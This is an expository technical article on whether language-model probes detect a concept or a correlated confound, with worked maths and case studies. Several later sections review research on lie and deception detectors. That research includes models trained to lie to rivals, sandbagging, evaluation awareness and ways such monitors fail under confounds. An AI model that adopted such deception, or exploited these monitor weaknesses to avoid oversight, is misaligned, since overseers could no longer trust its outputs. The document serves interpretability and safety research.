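# Measuring whether a language-model probe captures a concept apart from its confounds

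## Probes, concepts and confounds

A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of a text from the numbers a language model computes while processing that text. Researchers use probes to find out what information a model holds at a given point, such as whether a statement is true or whether a review is favourable. But different properties can be correlated in the data. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses BiasBios, a collection of short biographies in which 85% of the surgeons are men and 91% of the nurses are women. A probe trained to tell surgeons from nurses can therefore do well by telling men from women, even on new biographies from the same collection. Here occupation is the concept, the property the researcher wants the probe to read. Gender is a confound, another property that varies with the concept in the data, so that a probe can use it instead. A high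 score alone doesn't show which of the two the probe has found.

### How a probe works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, at each token position. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, the layer 20 activation for the last token of "Paris is in France" is a vector of 3,584 numbers.

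A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation $h$ by a weight, then adds up the results and a constant $k$: $\text{score} = w^\top h + k$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. With weights (2, −1) and no constant, the activation (3, 1) scores 5. Training fits the weights to labelled examples without changing the language model. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) lists logistic regression and ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, as common methods. The linear representation hypothesis gives some theoretical support for preferring linear probes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes it as the view that concepts form linear subspaces in a model's representations.

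The usual measure of success is the AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. If the positives score 3 and 1 and the negatives 2 and 0, three of the four possible pairs come out in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the classes backwards. When the scores of both classes follow Gaussian distributions, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_0^2$, there is a closed formula, for which *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) contains a short proof:

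$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

### Correlation, information and independence

Correlation measures the strength and direction of the linear relationship between two quantities. Suppose a concept $c$ and a confound $s$ are each +1 on half the examples and −1 on the other half, and they agree on 90% of examples. For balanced ±1 labels like these, correlation is twice the agreement rate minus one, so here it is 0.8. Correlation can miss nonlinear dependence. For example, if $x$ is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, $x$ and $x^2$ have zero correlation, although $x$ determines $x^2$.

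Entropy measures uncertainty. A label that is equally likely to be +1 or −1 has an entropy of 1 bit, while a label that is +1 on 99% of examples has an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Mutual information is how much the entropy of one variable drops when the other is known, $I(c;s) = H(c) - H(c \mid s)$. If $c$ and $s$ are both balanced and agree on 90% of examples, knowing $s$ leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about $c$, so the two labels share 0.53 bits. Unlike correlation, mutual information is zero only when the variables are independent.

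Independence can be marginal or conditional. Two variables are marginally independent if neither carries information about the other over all the data, as with two separate coin tosses. They are conditionally independent if neither carries information about the other once a third variable is fixed. For example, two thermometers in one room rise and fall together over the year, but at any given true temperature, knowing the error of one doesn't help predict the error of the other. Neither kind of independence implies the other. The two coin tosses are marginally independent, but if we know whether they matched, we can work out one from the other. A probe for $c$ that works at all will depend marginally on $s$, because $c$ does. A better sign that the probe tracks $s$ itself is a score that still varies with $s$ among examples with the same $c$. The choice between marginal and conditional dependence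 as a score comes up again with kernel measures.

### Three claims behind one score

In *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, Belinkov (2021) noted that early studies took good probing performance as a sign of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information, often without defining these terms. Some also inferred how the model does its task. These interpretations make at least three different claims.

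The weakest claim is decodability, which means that a classifier can predict the concept's label from the activation. A good score on held-out data supports this claim for data of the same kind. Belinkov explains that, in information-theoretic terms, training a probe amounts to estimating the mutual information between the property and the representation. But some or all of that information may come through the confound, and a probe can appear to detect a concept that the activation does not contain.

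A stronger claim is that the model represents the concept and the confound separately, so that one part of the activation follows the concept while the confound stays fixed, and another part follows the confound while the concept stays fixed. A probe's accuracy gives little evidence for this. Klein built synthetic activations by adding a concept direction, a confound direction and noise, then trained ordinary linear probes on data in which the two labels were uncorrelated. As the angle between the directions narrowed, the effect of changing the confound on the probe's score grew by 0.83 to 0.87 of the gap between the concept's two classes, while the AUROC changed by at most 0.03. Similar overlap occurs in real models. In restaurant reviews, the directions for sentiment about service and about food had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83, where 1 would mean the same direction.

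The third claim is separate use, meaning that the model's behaviour depends on the concept's part of the activation, and that this part can be changed with the expected effect while leaving the confound alone. Testing this claim requires an intervention. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, took a published truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and split the model's activations into features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of the thousands of directions it has learned. They told the model to answer factual statements falsely and then removed groups of features. Removing features that ranked high both in the probe's weights and in their influence on the model's answer switched that answer between True and False on 13% of statements when 16 features were removed, and on 27% when 54 were removed. Removing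 features that ranked high only in the probe's weights switched 6% of answers, and removing random features switched 1%.

Part of that contrast comes from the design, since Tiwari and colleagues chose the shared features partly for their influence on the answer they then measured. When they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% for the shared features against 8.5% for the probe's own. The low figure for the probe's own features is the more useful result, because removing them shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones did. A feature can evidently have a large effect on a probe's reading but little effect on the model's answer.

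Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied whether Gemma 3 4B distinguishes gains and losses that are still open from those already settled, a distinction that changes how people gamble. A direction computed from 756 pairs of prompts separated the two cases on new prompts. Steering, or adding that direction to the activation, left the median wager and the median risk choice unchanged at every strength they tried. Prompts further along the direction did go with larger wagers, by 84 Swiss francs per standard deviation. Adjusting for the prompt's subject, the amounts in it and similar properties exposed this association as confounded, reducing it to 5 francs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The null result from steering is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same kind of intervention also barely changed the model's answers when it was asked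 outright whether an outcome was open or settled. Steering may therefore have been a poor way to change the representation.

### A running example in two coordinates

A small model makes it possible to compute what a probe does with a confound. Let $c$ and $s$ be as above, with correlation $\rho = 0.8$, and let the activation have just two coordinates:

$$a = c + \text{noise of variance } v_a = 1, \qquad b = s + \text{noise of variance } v_b = 0.25$$

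The noise terms are Gaussian and independent of each other and of both labels. This setup simplifies the synthetic data in Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, where 100 "core" features encode the label and 100 less noisy "spurious" features encode an attribute that matches the label on 90% of examples.

The concept has a coordinate to itself, so separate representation holds by construction. The question is what a probe trained to predict $c$ will read. Least squares chooses $w_a$ and $w_b$ to minimise the average of $(c - w_a a - w_b b)^2$. Every variable has mean zero, so the constant drops out. The averages that matter are $E[a^2] = 1 + v_a$, $E[b^2] = 1 + v_b$, $E[ab] = \rho$, $E[ac] = 1$ and $E[bc] = \rho$. Setting both derivatives to zero gives

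$$(1+v_a)\,w_a + \rho\,w_b = 1, \qquad \rho\,w_a + (1+v_b)\,w_b = \rho$$

and the solution is

$$w_a = \frac{1+v_b-\rho^2}{D}, \qquad w_b = \frac{\rho\,v_a}{D}, \qquad D = (1+v_a)(1+v_b)-\rho^2$$

With the numbers above, $D = 1.86$, $w_a = 0.61/1.86 = 0.33$ and $w_b = 0.80/1.86 = 0.43$. The probe puts more weight on the confound's coordinate than on the concept's. Flipping $s$ alone moves the average score by 0.86, and flipping $c$ alone moves it by 0.66.

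To get the AUROC, split the examples by whether the labels agree. Among positive examples the mean score is 0.76 when $s$ agrees with $c$ and −0.10 when it does not; for negative examples the signs reverse. The noise in the score has variance $0.33^2 \times 1 + 0.43^2 \times 0.25 \approx 0.154$. A random pair of one positive and one negative example falls into one of these cases:

- Both examples have agreeing labels (81% of pairs), and the positive one ranks higher with probability 0.997.
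- Exactly one of them has agreeing labels (18%), and the probability is 0.88.
- Neither has (1%), and the probability is 0.36.

The weighted average is 0.97. The 0.36 in the last case is also the probe's AUROC on conflict examples, where the concept and the confound imply opposite answers, so the probe does worse than chance on them. A probe that reads only $a$ has an AUROC of $\Phi(2/\sqrt{2}) = 0.92$ for any value of $s$.

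| Probe | All examples | Labels agree | Conflict examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares (0.33 on $a$, 0.43 on $b$) | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.36 |
| Reads only $a$ | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Reads only $b$ | 0.90 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

Ordinary validation compares probes on held-out examples drawn from the same mix as the training data, as in the first column, and therefore selects the confounded probe. With a threshold at zero, this least-squares probe is also more accurate, at 92% against 84% for the probe on $a$ alone. More data would not help, since these are the values for an unlimited sample. The best possible classifier for this population, which combines the exact probabilities, also relies on $b$ and does no better than guessing on conflict examples, so the problem is not caused by least squares or linearity. On the whole data set, even the probe that reads only the confound (bottom row)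 scores within 0.02 of the probe on $a$ alone.

The example also shows how a confounded probe can mislead an intervention. Suppose the model's answer depends only on $b$, and not on the concept's coordinate $a$. Someone who steers along the probe's weights adds 0.43 to $b$ for every 0.33 added to $a$. The change in $b$ changes the answer, but they wrongly attribute the effect to the concept.

### What pushes a probe towards the confound

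The weight on $b$ is proportional to $\rho v_a$, the correlation times the noise in the concept's own coordinate, so it is zero if either is zero. If $v_a$ falls from 1 to 0.1, the weight on $b$ drops from 1.3 to 0.13 times the weight on $a$, and the AUROC on conflict examples rises above 0.99. A given correlation therefore does less harm when the model represents the concept more cleanly.

Klein's measurements on real activations fit this pattern. All the probes were trained on data in which concept and confound agreed 90% of the time, as in the running example. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, probes for surgeon against nurse reached an AUROC of 0.998, and the best of them still scored 0.83 to 0.97 on conflict examples. Toxicity in online comments is harder to decode, and the confound there was any mention of Muslims or LGBTQ people. The best probes scored about 0.93 overall but 0.35 to 0.41 on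 conflict examples, so they tended to rank harmless comments that mention these groups above toxic comments that do not. These figures are close to the running example's 0.97 and 0.36 partly by luck, but the mechanism looks the same. The conflict figure alone does not measure separation, however, because, as Klein points out, a score that simply reverses the confound would rank every conflict example correctly.

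If the concept's coordinate has no noise, the formula gives $b$ no weight. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a general version of this for labels that depend linearly on the core features, up to random label noise. Least squares without a penalty then learns no systematic reliance on the spurious features, however strongly they correlate with the core ones. Adding a ridge penalty causes such reliance. In the two-coordinate model, a penalty of strength $\lambda$ has the same effect on the weights as adding noise of variance $\lambda$ to both coordinates, so $w_b$ becomes proportional to $\rho(v_a + \lambda)$. Bombari and Mondelli also showed that the penalty with the lowest test loss lies in a range where reliance on the spurious features is positive and still increasing with the penalty. Tuning the penalty on ordinary held-out data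 therefore improves the score but leaves some confounding.

Other training methods can pick up the confound even without noise. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) studied probes that maximise the margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Logistic regression approaches the same solution on separable data if training runs long enough. They proved that such a probe will use other features even when the concept's own features classify every example correctly, provided the other features also separate the examples nearest the boundary. For example, suppose the positives lie at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and the negatives at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), with the concept in the first coordinate and the confound in the second. A probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies every point correctly with a margin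 of 1. Weighting both coordinates equally still classifies every point correctly and increases the margin to 1.41, so the maximum-margin probe gives the confound as much weight as the concept. The training data includes two points where the concept and confound conflict, (3, −1) and (−3, 1), but their concept values are large enough that the probe still classifies them correctly.

When activations have many coordinates, training on conflict examples may not be enough either, even if those examples are given extra weight. Sagawa and colleagues gave minority groups extra weight in training and varied the size of the classifier. On their synthetic data, the best small model had an error of 28.5% on its worst group. Large models levelled off at around 55%, although their average error was lower. The large models had memorised the minority training examples and relied on the spurious features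 for everything else. A probe could do the same whenever activations have more coordinates than there are training examples, as with Klein's probes for Qwen2.5-7B, which used 2,000 texts and 3,584 coordinates. A stronger regularisation penalty reduced worst-group error in Sagawa and colleagues' large models but had the opposite effect in Bombari and Mondelli's regression, so neither more nor less regularisation reliably makes a probe less dependent on confounds.

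Distrusting the highest scores does not correct for the problem either. Among reasonably accurate probes trained at 90% agreement, Klein found that the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity to the confound ranged from −0.61 to +0.38 depending on the data set and the model, so higher-scoring probes were less confounded in some settings and more confounded in others.

All this assumes that some training examples break the correlation. If $c$ and $s$ always agree, the weights on $a$ and $b$ are proportional to $v_b$ and $v_a$, so the probe favours whichever coordinate is less noisy. In the running example, it would put four times as much weight on $b$ as on $a$ and score 0.03 on later conflict examples. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports a real case, in which the training examples for a truth probe on a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model almost never separated the truth from the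 model's own answer. The probe scored 0.006 where the two were opposed.

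## Choosing data in which the concept and the confound disagree

If the concept and the confound have the same label on every example in a dataset, no metric computed from that dataset can distinguish a probe for one from a probe for the other. Training uses only the activations and the labels, which are identical for both probes, so the weights, held-out accuracy and mutual information are identical too. More data of the same kind doesn't help. Conflict examples do, because the concept and the confound have different labels on them, so the two probes should disagree.

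### One probe with two meanings

Jayabahu, in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement between candidate labels perfect aliasing, and built a game to produce it. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example that an access flag is 1. A user who claims to be an ally or a rival then asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, and each prompt sets a new code, such as L for 0 and K for 1. With that code and a secret bit of 1, the four labels that Jayabahu recorded are:

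| Label | Meaning | Ally trial | Rival trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer the task calls for | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the letter for that answer comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Emitted | The model's actual answer, as a bit | varies | varies |

Truth and action are identical on ally trials, so a probe fitted on those trials alone is a truth probe and an action probe at once. On rival trials the two labels are opposites. Let $f$ be the probe's score, $x_1$ a random rival trial with secret bit 1 and $x_0$ one with secret bit 0. If ties count as half, then

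$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}} = P(f(x_1) > f(x_0)) + \tfrac12 P(f(x_1) = f(x_0))$$

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{action}} = P(f(x_0) > f(x_1)) + \tfrac12 P(f(x_1) = f(x_0))$$

The second line reverses the inequality because the positive examples for action are the trials with secret bit 0. Together the terms cover every possible outcome once, so the two AUROCs sum to one. This follows from the labels and holds for any model or probe. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is therefore an AUROC of 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

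Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it answered falsely on every rival trial tested. The ally-fitted probe scored 0.006 at the final layer, averaged over three training runs. A mixed-fitted probe, trained on both ally and rival trials with the secret bit as its label, scored 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still read the bit perfectly, though someone with only the ally-fitted probe might have concluded that the model had hidden it or stopped representing it.

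Ally-fitted probes do not always invert. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on truth. The ally trials alone could not show whether a probe would invert. Reversing the sign of an inverted probe would not fix it, because the probe would then rank the ally trials backwards.

Mixed fitting used 700 trials and ally fitting about 350. Jayabahu ran no test with equal numbers, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the conflict examples alone. The smaller sample is unlikely to explain the inversion, though, because too little data would normally push a score towards 0.5, not 0.

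The other, more serious weakness is that the prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed-fitted probe may be reading a retained copy of the input. In a variant of the game, the model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities under a stated rule. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, the mixed-fitted probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This is evidence against simple copying, but the model lied on only 55% of rival trials, and three attempts to teach the behaviour by reinforcement learning failed, so the main result still depends on stated bits.

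The same variant shows how easily a prompt template can create aliasing. When Jayabahu kept the comparison rule fixed, the bit depended only on whether the larger or smaller quantity came first. A probe fitted on those prompts scored 0.000 at layers 16 and 20 when the rule was reversed.

### Frozen and refitted probes

Aliasing can also distort comparisons between prompts, training checkpoints or models. If a researcher fits a new probe in each condition, a change in score may come from the activations or from the probe. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions about deceiving rivals. Probes refitted on the ally trials for each wording scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted under one reference wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14. The gap was largest for one wording, where the refitted probe scored 0.080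 and the frozen one 0.986. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so ordinary validation could not distinguish them.

Freezing a probe is also risky, because the concept may lie along a different direction in the new condition. A mixed-fitted probe frozen on the stated-bit game fell to 0.282 on one version of the inferred-bit game, where refitted probes reached 1.000. It makes sense to report both scores, because a fall in only the frozen score suggests that the direction has changed. If only the refitted score falls, refitting itself may have caused the drop.

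### Truth against the model's own judgement

In Jayabahu's game, the task fixes the rival labels. A model's judgement of its own answer is harder to control, and it usually agrees with the truth. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, used repeated sampling to find cases where the two conflict. Four models answered thousands of maths and film questions, eight times each. For each question that a model had answered both rightly and wrongly, Lu took one answer of each kind, asked the model whether each was correct, and kept the pair if the model was confident both times. This gave between 249 and 2,146 conflict examples for each model and subject, consisting of right answers that the model judged wrong and wrong answers that it judged right.

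Lu then computed a direction from correctness labels alone, by subtracting the average activation for wrong answers from the average for right ones, and tested it on the other subject. In all eight tests, the direction tended to rank wrong answers that were endorsed above right answers that were rejected. The AUROC for this reversed order ranged from 0.567 to 0.874.

With all four combinations available, it is possible to compare right and wrong answers while holding the model's judgement fixed. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the average activations for right answers that the model endorsed and rejected, and $\mu_C$ and $\mu_D$ the same for wrong answers. The balanced correctness direction is

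$$w = \tfrac12\left[(\mu_A - \mu_C) + (\mu_B - \mu_D)\right]$$

This direction also ranked the conflict examples backwards, with an AUROC for correctness of 0.167 to 0.441 across subjects. The equivalent direction for self-judgement had an AUROC of 0.572 to 0.928 on its own label.

A simplified form of Lu's model of the activations suggests a reason. Suppose correctness adds $\pm u$ to the activation and self-judgement adds $\pm v$. On balanced data, the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers is then $w = 2u$. Scored along $w$, right answers the model rejected and wrong answers it endorsed differ on average by $4(\lVert u \rVert^2 - u \cdot v)$. This is negative when $u \cdot v$ exceeds $\lVert u \rVert^2$, which requires the directions to overlap and the self-judgement signal to be stronger. Balancing the data removes the correlation between the labels, but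 the directions can still overlap. A classifier fitted on all four groups could learn to cancel the overlap, but Lu's directions couldn't because they came from averages.

### Stress tests of lie detectors

Many lie-detection data sets contain lies that researchers told the model to produce, which makes the system prompt a confound. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) put factual questions to three models, prompting each to answer once as a helpful assistant and once as a persona who rejects the facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. This produced 8,916 answers across 15 personas. If each answer keeps its own system prompt, a probe can predict the label from the prompt alone. The researchers therefore placed both the true and the false answer under the persona's prompt, a method they call shared-persona prefill.

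One of the probes tested comes from *Did you lie?* (2026). It reads the activation when the model answers a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. Its training data includes lies that the model later confessed and lies that it denied, so a "no" can follow either a lie or an honest answer. But every lie in the data follows an instruction to lie. The table gives AUROCs averaged over personas, first with each answer under its own prompt and then with both answers under the persona's prompt.

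| Probe | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" | 0.901 → 0.328 | 0.962 → 0.595 | 1.000 → 0.171 |
| DolusChat (true and false answers to the same prompts) | 0.906 → 0.901 | 0.885 → 0.934 | 0.905 → 0.955 |
| Plain true and false statements | 0.899 → 0.885 | 0.735 → 0.668 | 0.672 → 0.215 |
| New probe (adds instruction conflicts) | 0.980 → 0.976 | 0.945 → 0.900 | 0.964 → 0.988 |

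The "Did you lie?" probe fell below chance on two models. Moving answers to a different prompt was not enough to cause this, since the same probe scored 0.991 on Llama when both answers appeared under the ordinary assistant prompt. The DolusChat probe performed much better, as expected, since its training pairs share a system prompt.

Shared-persona prefill stops the prompt from revealing the label, but it also makes truth conflict with compliance and likelihood. Under a flat-earther's prompt, for example, the true answer disobeys the instruction and is less likely than the false one. von Klinski and colleagues tested these two confounds separately, along with agreement with a persona's private belief. In the compliance test, the correct answer to a sum broke a formatting rule and the wrong answer followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance on this test with Llama,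 most of them under 0.2.

Their new probe's training data includes instruction conflicts. For example, a system prompt tells the model to answer "No" to every question, and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The data includes both answers, with "Yes" labelled true and "No" labelled false. A probe trained only on these examples could succeed by detecting disobedience. The rest of the data, plain true and false statements, rules that out, much as ally and rival trials do in mixed fitting. In an ablation on Llama that kept the original topics, adding the conflicts raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000 and the shared-persona score from 0.885 to 0.975. The new probe's average never fell below 0.900 across the three models, although it scored only 0.693 on one persona, a British wizard, with Gemma 3.

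The shared-persona test still has some confounds. Its false answers are in the persona's voice and its true ones in the assistant's, so a detector of tone could also pass. The researchers also discarded questions that the assistant answered wrongly, so factual truth and the model's default belief always agree in the data. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three confound tests but 0.171 under shared personas, so something those tests don't cover must be causing the low score.

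In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Sachin Kumar (2026) examined how writing style affects probes that separate answers Gemma 3 models gave under honest and deceptive system prompts. When the 27-billion-parameter model also had to write like a pirate, a robot or one of six other characters, the average AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.485. Kumar then added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four. The average AUROC on these unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model.

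The added styles account for only part of the improvement. Kumar chose a different layer of the larger model for the second experiment, and at that layer the probe without added styles already scored 0.921 on the same four. The comparable score for the smaller model was 0.916, so the added styles contributed about 0.06 in each case.

Style augmentation also leaves the deceptive prompt aligned with the label. In 29% to 41% of the "deceptive" examples, the model gave the correct answer despite the instruction to lie. The original probes detected these failed lies as well as the successful ones, with AUROCs of 0.998 to 1.000 for both. Kumar concludes that the original probes detect the deceptive prompt, and that the augmented probes probably do too.

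Broader training data may also help. The probe in *Telling FIBS* (2026), trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families, had a median AUROC of 0.94 on models with hidden goals, compared with 0.75 for the "Did you lie?" probe. The two probes also differ in architecture and in which activations they read, so the data may not account for all of the difference.

### Building the data set

The first step is to list every property that could produce the same labels as the concept. For a lie detector, that includes the instruction, the prompt template, the style and length of the answer, its likelihood, the output token and the model's own opinion. The next is to measure how often each one agrees with the concept. For data with equal numbers of honest and deceptive instructions, Jayabahu gives the rate at which "told to lie" agrees with "lied":

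$$\gamma = \tfrac12\left[(1 - d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

Here each $d$ is the share of answers under that instruction that are lies. If Kumar's models never lied under the honest prompt, the two labels agreed on roughly 80% to 85% of examples. Labelling by the answer instead of the prompt would turn the remaining examples into conflict examples for training.

Crossing the labels means collecting examples of every combination of them. Devbunova (2026) did this in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* for probes meant to detect whether a model is being tested. The usual training data contrasts benchmark questions with casual user requests. A probe trained that way on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct misclassified 94.5% of user requests as tests when they were formatted as benchmark questions. After training on all four combinations of purpose and format, this error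 rate fell to 7.2%.

Devbunova's crossing is incomplete, however, because both groups of user requests come from one collection, ShareGPT, and both groups of tests come from others. The probe could still be detecting the source. Rewriting can also add clues. Some reformatted requests accidentally contained answers, and until Devbunova removed them, the original probe classified only 55% to 70% of the reformatted requests as tests.

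Minimal pairs offer tighter control. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) combined 340 contexts, such as professions, with paired markers such as "man" and "woman", so that only the marker differed within a pair. Each additional two-valued label doubles the number of combinations, so when there are many confounds it is easier to randomise them, as Jayabahu did with the letters. Tests of deception probes also need honest examples that look deceptive. *Position* (2026) reports that existing probes often give false positives on harmless sarcasm and recitation.

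If some combinations have more examples than others, the researcher can discard examples or reweight them. With 90% agreement, giving each conflict example nine times the weight brings the correlation to zero, and the least-squares probe in the running example would then no longer rely on the confound. Reweighting reduces precision, however. By the standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, 1,000 examples weighted this way give about as much precision as 360 equally weighted ones. A large classifier may also memorise the heavily weighted examples, as Sagawa and colleagues found, and reweighting cannot help when a group has no examples.

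Test data should use templates that the probe hasn't seen. Jayabahu's probes for detecting a deceptive instruction scored 0.989 to 1.000 on test rows that shared a game episode with training rows, but 0.66 to 0.95 when whole episodes and wordings were held out of training. Part of the drop may come from the smaller training set in the second split. Both members of a minimal pair should also be on the same side of the split.

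Fang, Nguyen and Oberski (2022), in *Evaluating the Construct Validity of Text Embeddings with Application to Survey Questions*, used a similar split for sentence length, a confound they couldn't remove because it varied with every other property of their survey questions. They used sentences of different lengths for training and testing. This prevents a probe from succeeding by memorizing which answer goes with each length, though it could still use a steady trend with length that holds across both sets.

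Conflict examples need their own score, because a pooled score can hide complete failure on them. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), lies told without an instruction made up only 271 of the 2,979 deceptive test responses from an 8-billion-parameter model and 122 of the 2,928 from a 70-billion-parameter model. The detectors separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly but barely detected the uninstructed ones. A detector that was perfect on instructed lies and guessed on the rest would still have a pooled AUROC of 0.95 for the smaller model and 0.98 for the larger one.

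### When conflict examples are rare or missing

The number of trials needed rises quickly as two labels come to agree. If they agree on a share $p$ of examples and the test requires at least $n_{\min}$ conflict examples, Jayabahu puts the minimum at

$$N \ge \frac{n_{\min}}{1-p}$$

Collecting 25 conflict examples takes 100 trials if the concept and the confound agree in 75% of them, 500 at 95% agreement and 2,500 at 99%. If they always agree, no number of trials is enough. Even 25 conflict examples is very few. With 25 in each class, the AUROC of a probe that performs at chance has a standard error of about 0.08, so any value between roughly 0.34 and 0.66 is consistent with chance.

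The agreement rate must also come from the subset used in the test. For Qwen2.5-14B, "told to lie" and "lied" agreed 98.5% of the time, and every disagreement was a lie under the honest instruction. The model obeyed on all 1,490 trials where it was told to deceive, so the sample could not show whether a probe separates lying from merely having the instruction to lie. From the overall rate alone, it would seem that a larger sample would yield enough conflicts.

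Repeated sampling sometimes produces the missing cases in which the concept and the confound disagree, as it did for Lu. Otherwise, researchers can insert answers that the model would rarely give, as in the instruction conflicts. They can create as many cases as they need this way, but the model didn't generate the inserted answers, so a probe that classifies them correctly may still miss spontaneous lies.

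Mixed fitting is harder to use for monitoring, because if nobody has yet caught a model lying, there are no labelled lies from it to include. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried to do without labels from the target setting. They took activations from role-played deception and found the top 100 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They had a language model read the examples at both ends of each component and judge whether the contrast would carry over to other kinds of deception. They then trained a probe on the 19 components it rated highest.

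The method raised the AUROC from 0.706 to 0.881 on reports about insider trading, and from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Using target labels to choose the components gave 0.929 and 0.832, so the method achieved 78% and 25% of the improvement possible with those labels. Without target labels, a researcher couldn't tell whether to expect a large or small gain in a new setting.

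If none of these options is available, an accurate description of the probe includes both labels, for example "truth or the prescribed answer". Training penalties for ambiguous labels, discussed with independence penalties, can produce alternative probes, but choosing between them still requires evidence from outside the data in which the two labels always agree.

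## Comparing the probe with simpler predictors

Conflict examples are often scarce, but a researcher can always compare a probe with a simpler predictor that lacks something the probe has, such as access to the model's activations. If the simpler predictor scores about as well, the probe's score is no evidence that what the simpler predictor lacks matters.

The most direct baseline for a suspected confound is a predictor that uses only the confound. On BiasBios biographies with equal numbers of surgeons and nurses, guessing "surgeon" for every man and "nurse" for every woman is right 88% of the time, so an accuracy of 88% is no evidence that a probe captures occupation. A probe can also beat this baseline and still rely on the confound. In the running example, the confound's label alone has an AUROC of 0.90 and the least-squares probe has 0.97, yet the probe does worse than chance on conflict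 examples.

### Random labels

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed a different worry, that a probe might simply memorise the task. For example, a probe for parts of speech can learn which tag usually goes with each word, without using anything grammatical in the activation. To measure this, they gave every distinct word one random tag and kept it for all occurrences of the word. A probe can succeed on this control task only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

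$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a difference (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The extra 0.1 points of accuracy on real tags could easily come from memorisation. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

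Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's second layer reached 96.6% accuracy, lower than on the first layer, but their selectivity was higher, at 31.4. Probes on an untrained network running on ELMo's word embeddings reached 96.3% accuracy, with a selectivity of 20.6. By accuracy alone, the second layer seems barely better than the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the second layer rely less on word identity.

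The method remains in use. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* applies it to 12 concepts throughout a model's training, assigning a random label to each word pair or triple where the concept depends on word sequences. But a control task can differ too much from the real one. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but has a single tag in the control task, so the best model for the control simply memorises each word's tag. High control accuracy can also come partly from the activations, which can make each word easy to identify. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% on a control task for a method that its other tests had ranked as the most selective.

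Selectivity does not protect against most confounds. In the running example, the control task gives each example a random label, so there is nothing to learn and the control AUROC is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from every score still leaves the confounded probe ahead, with a selectivity of 0.47 compared with 0.42 for the probe that reads only $a$.

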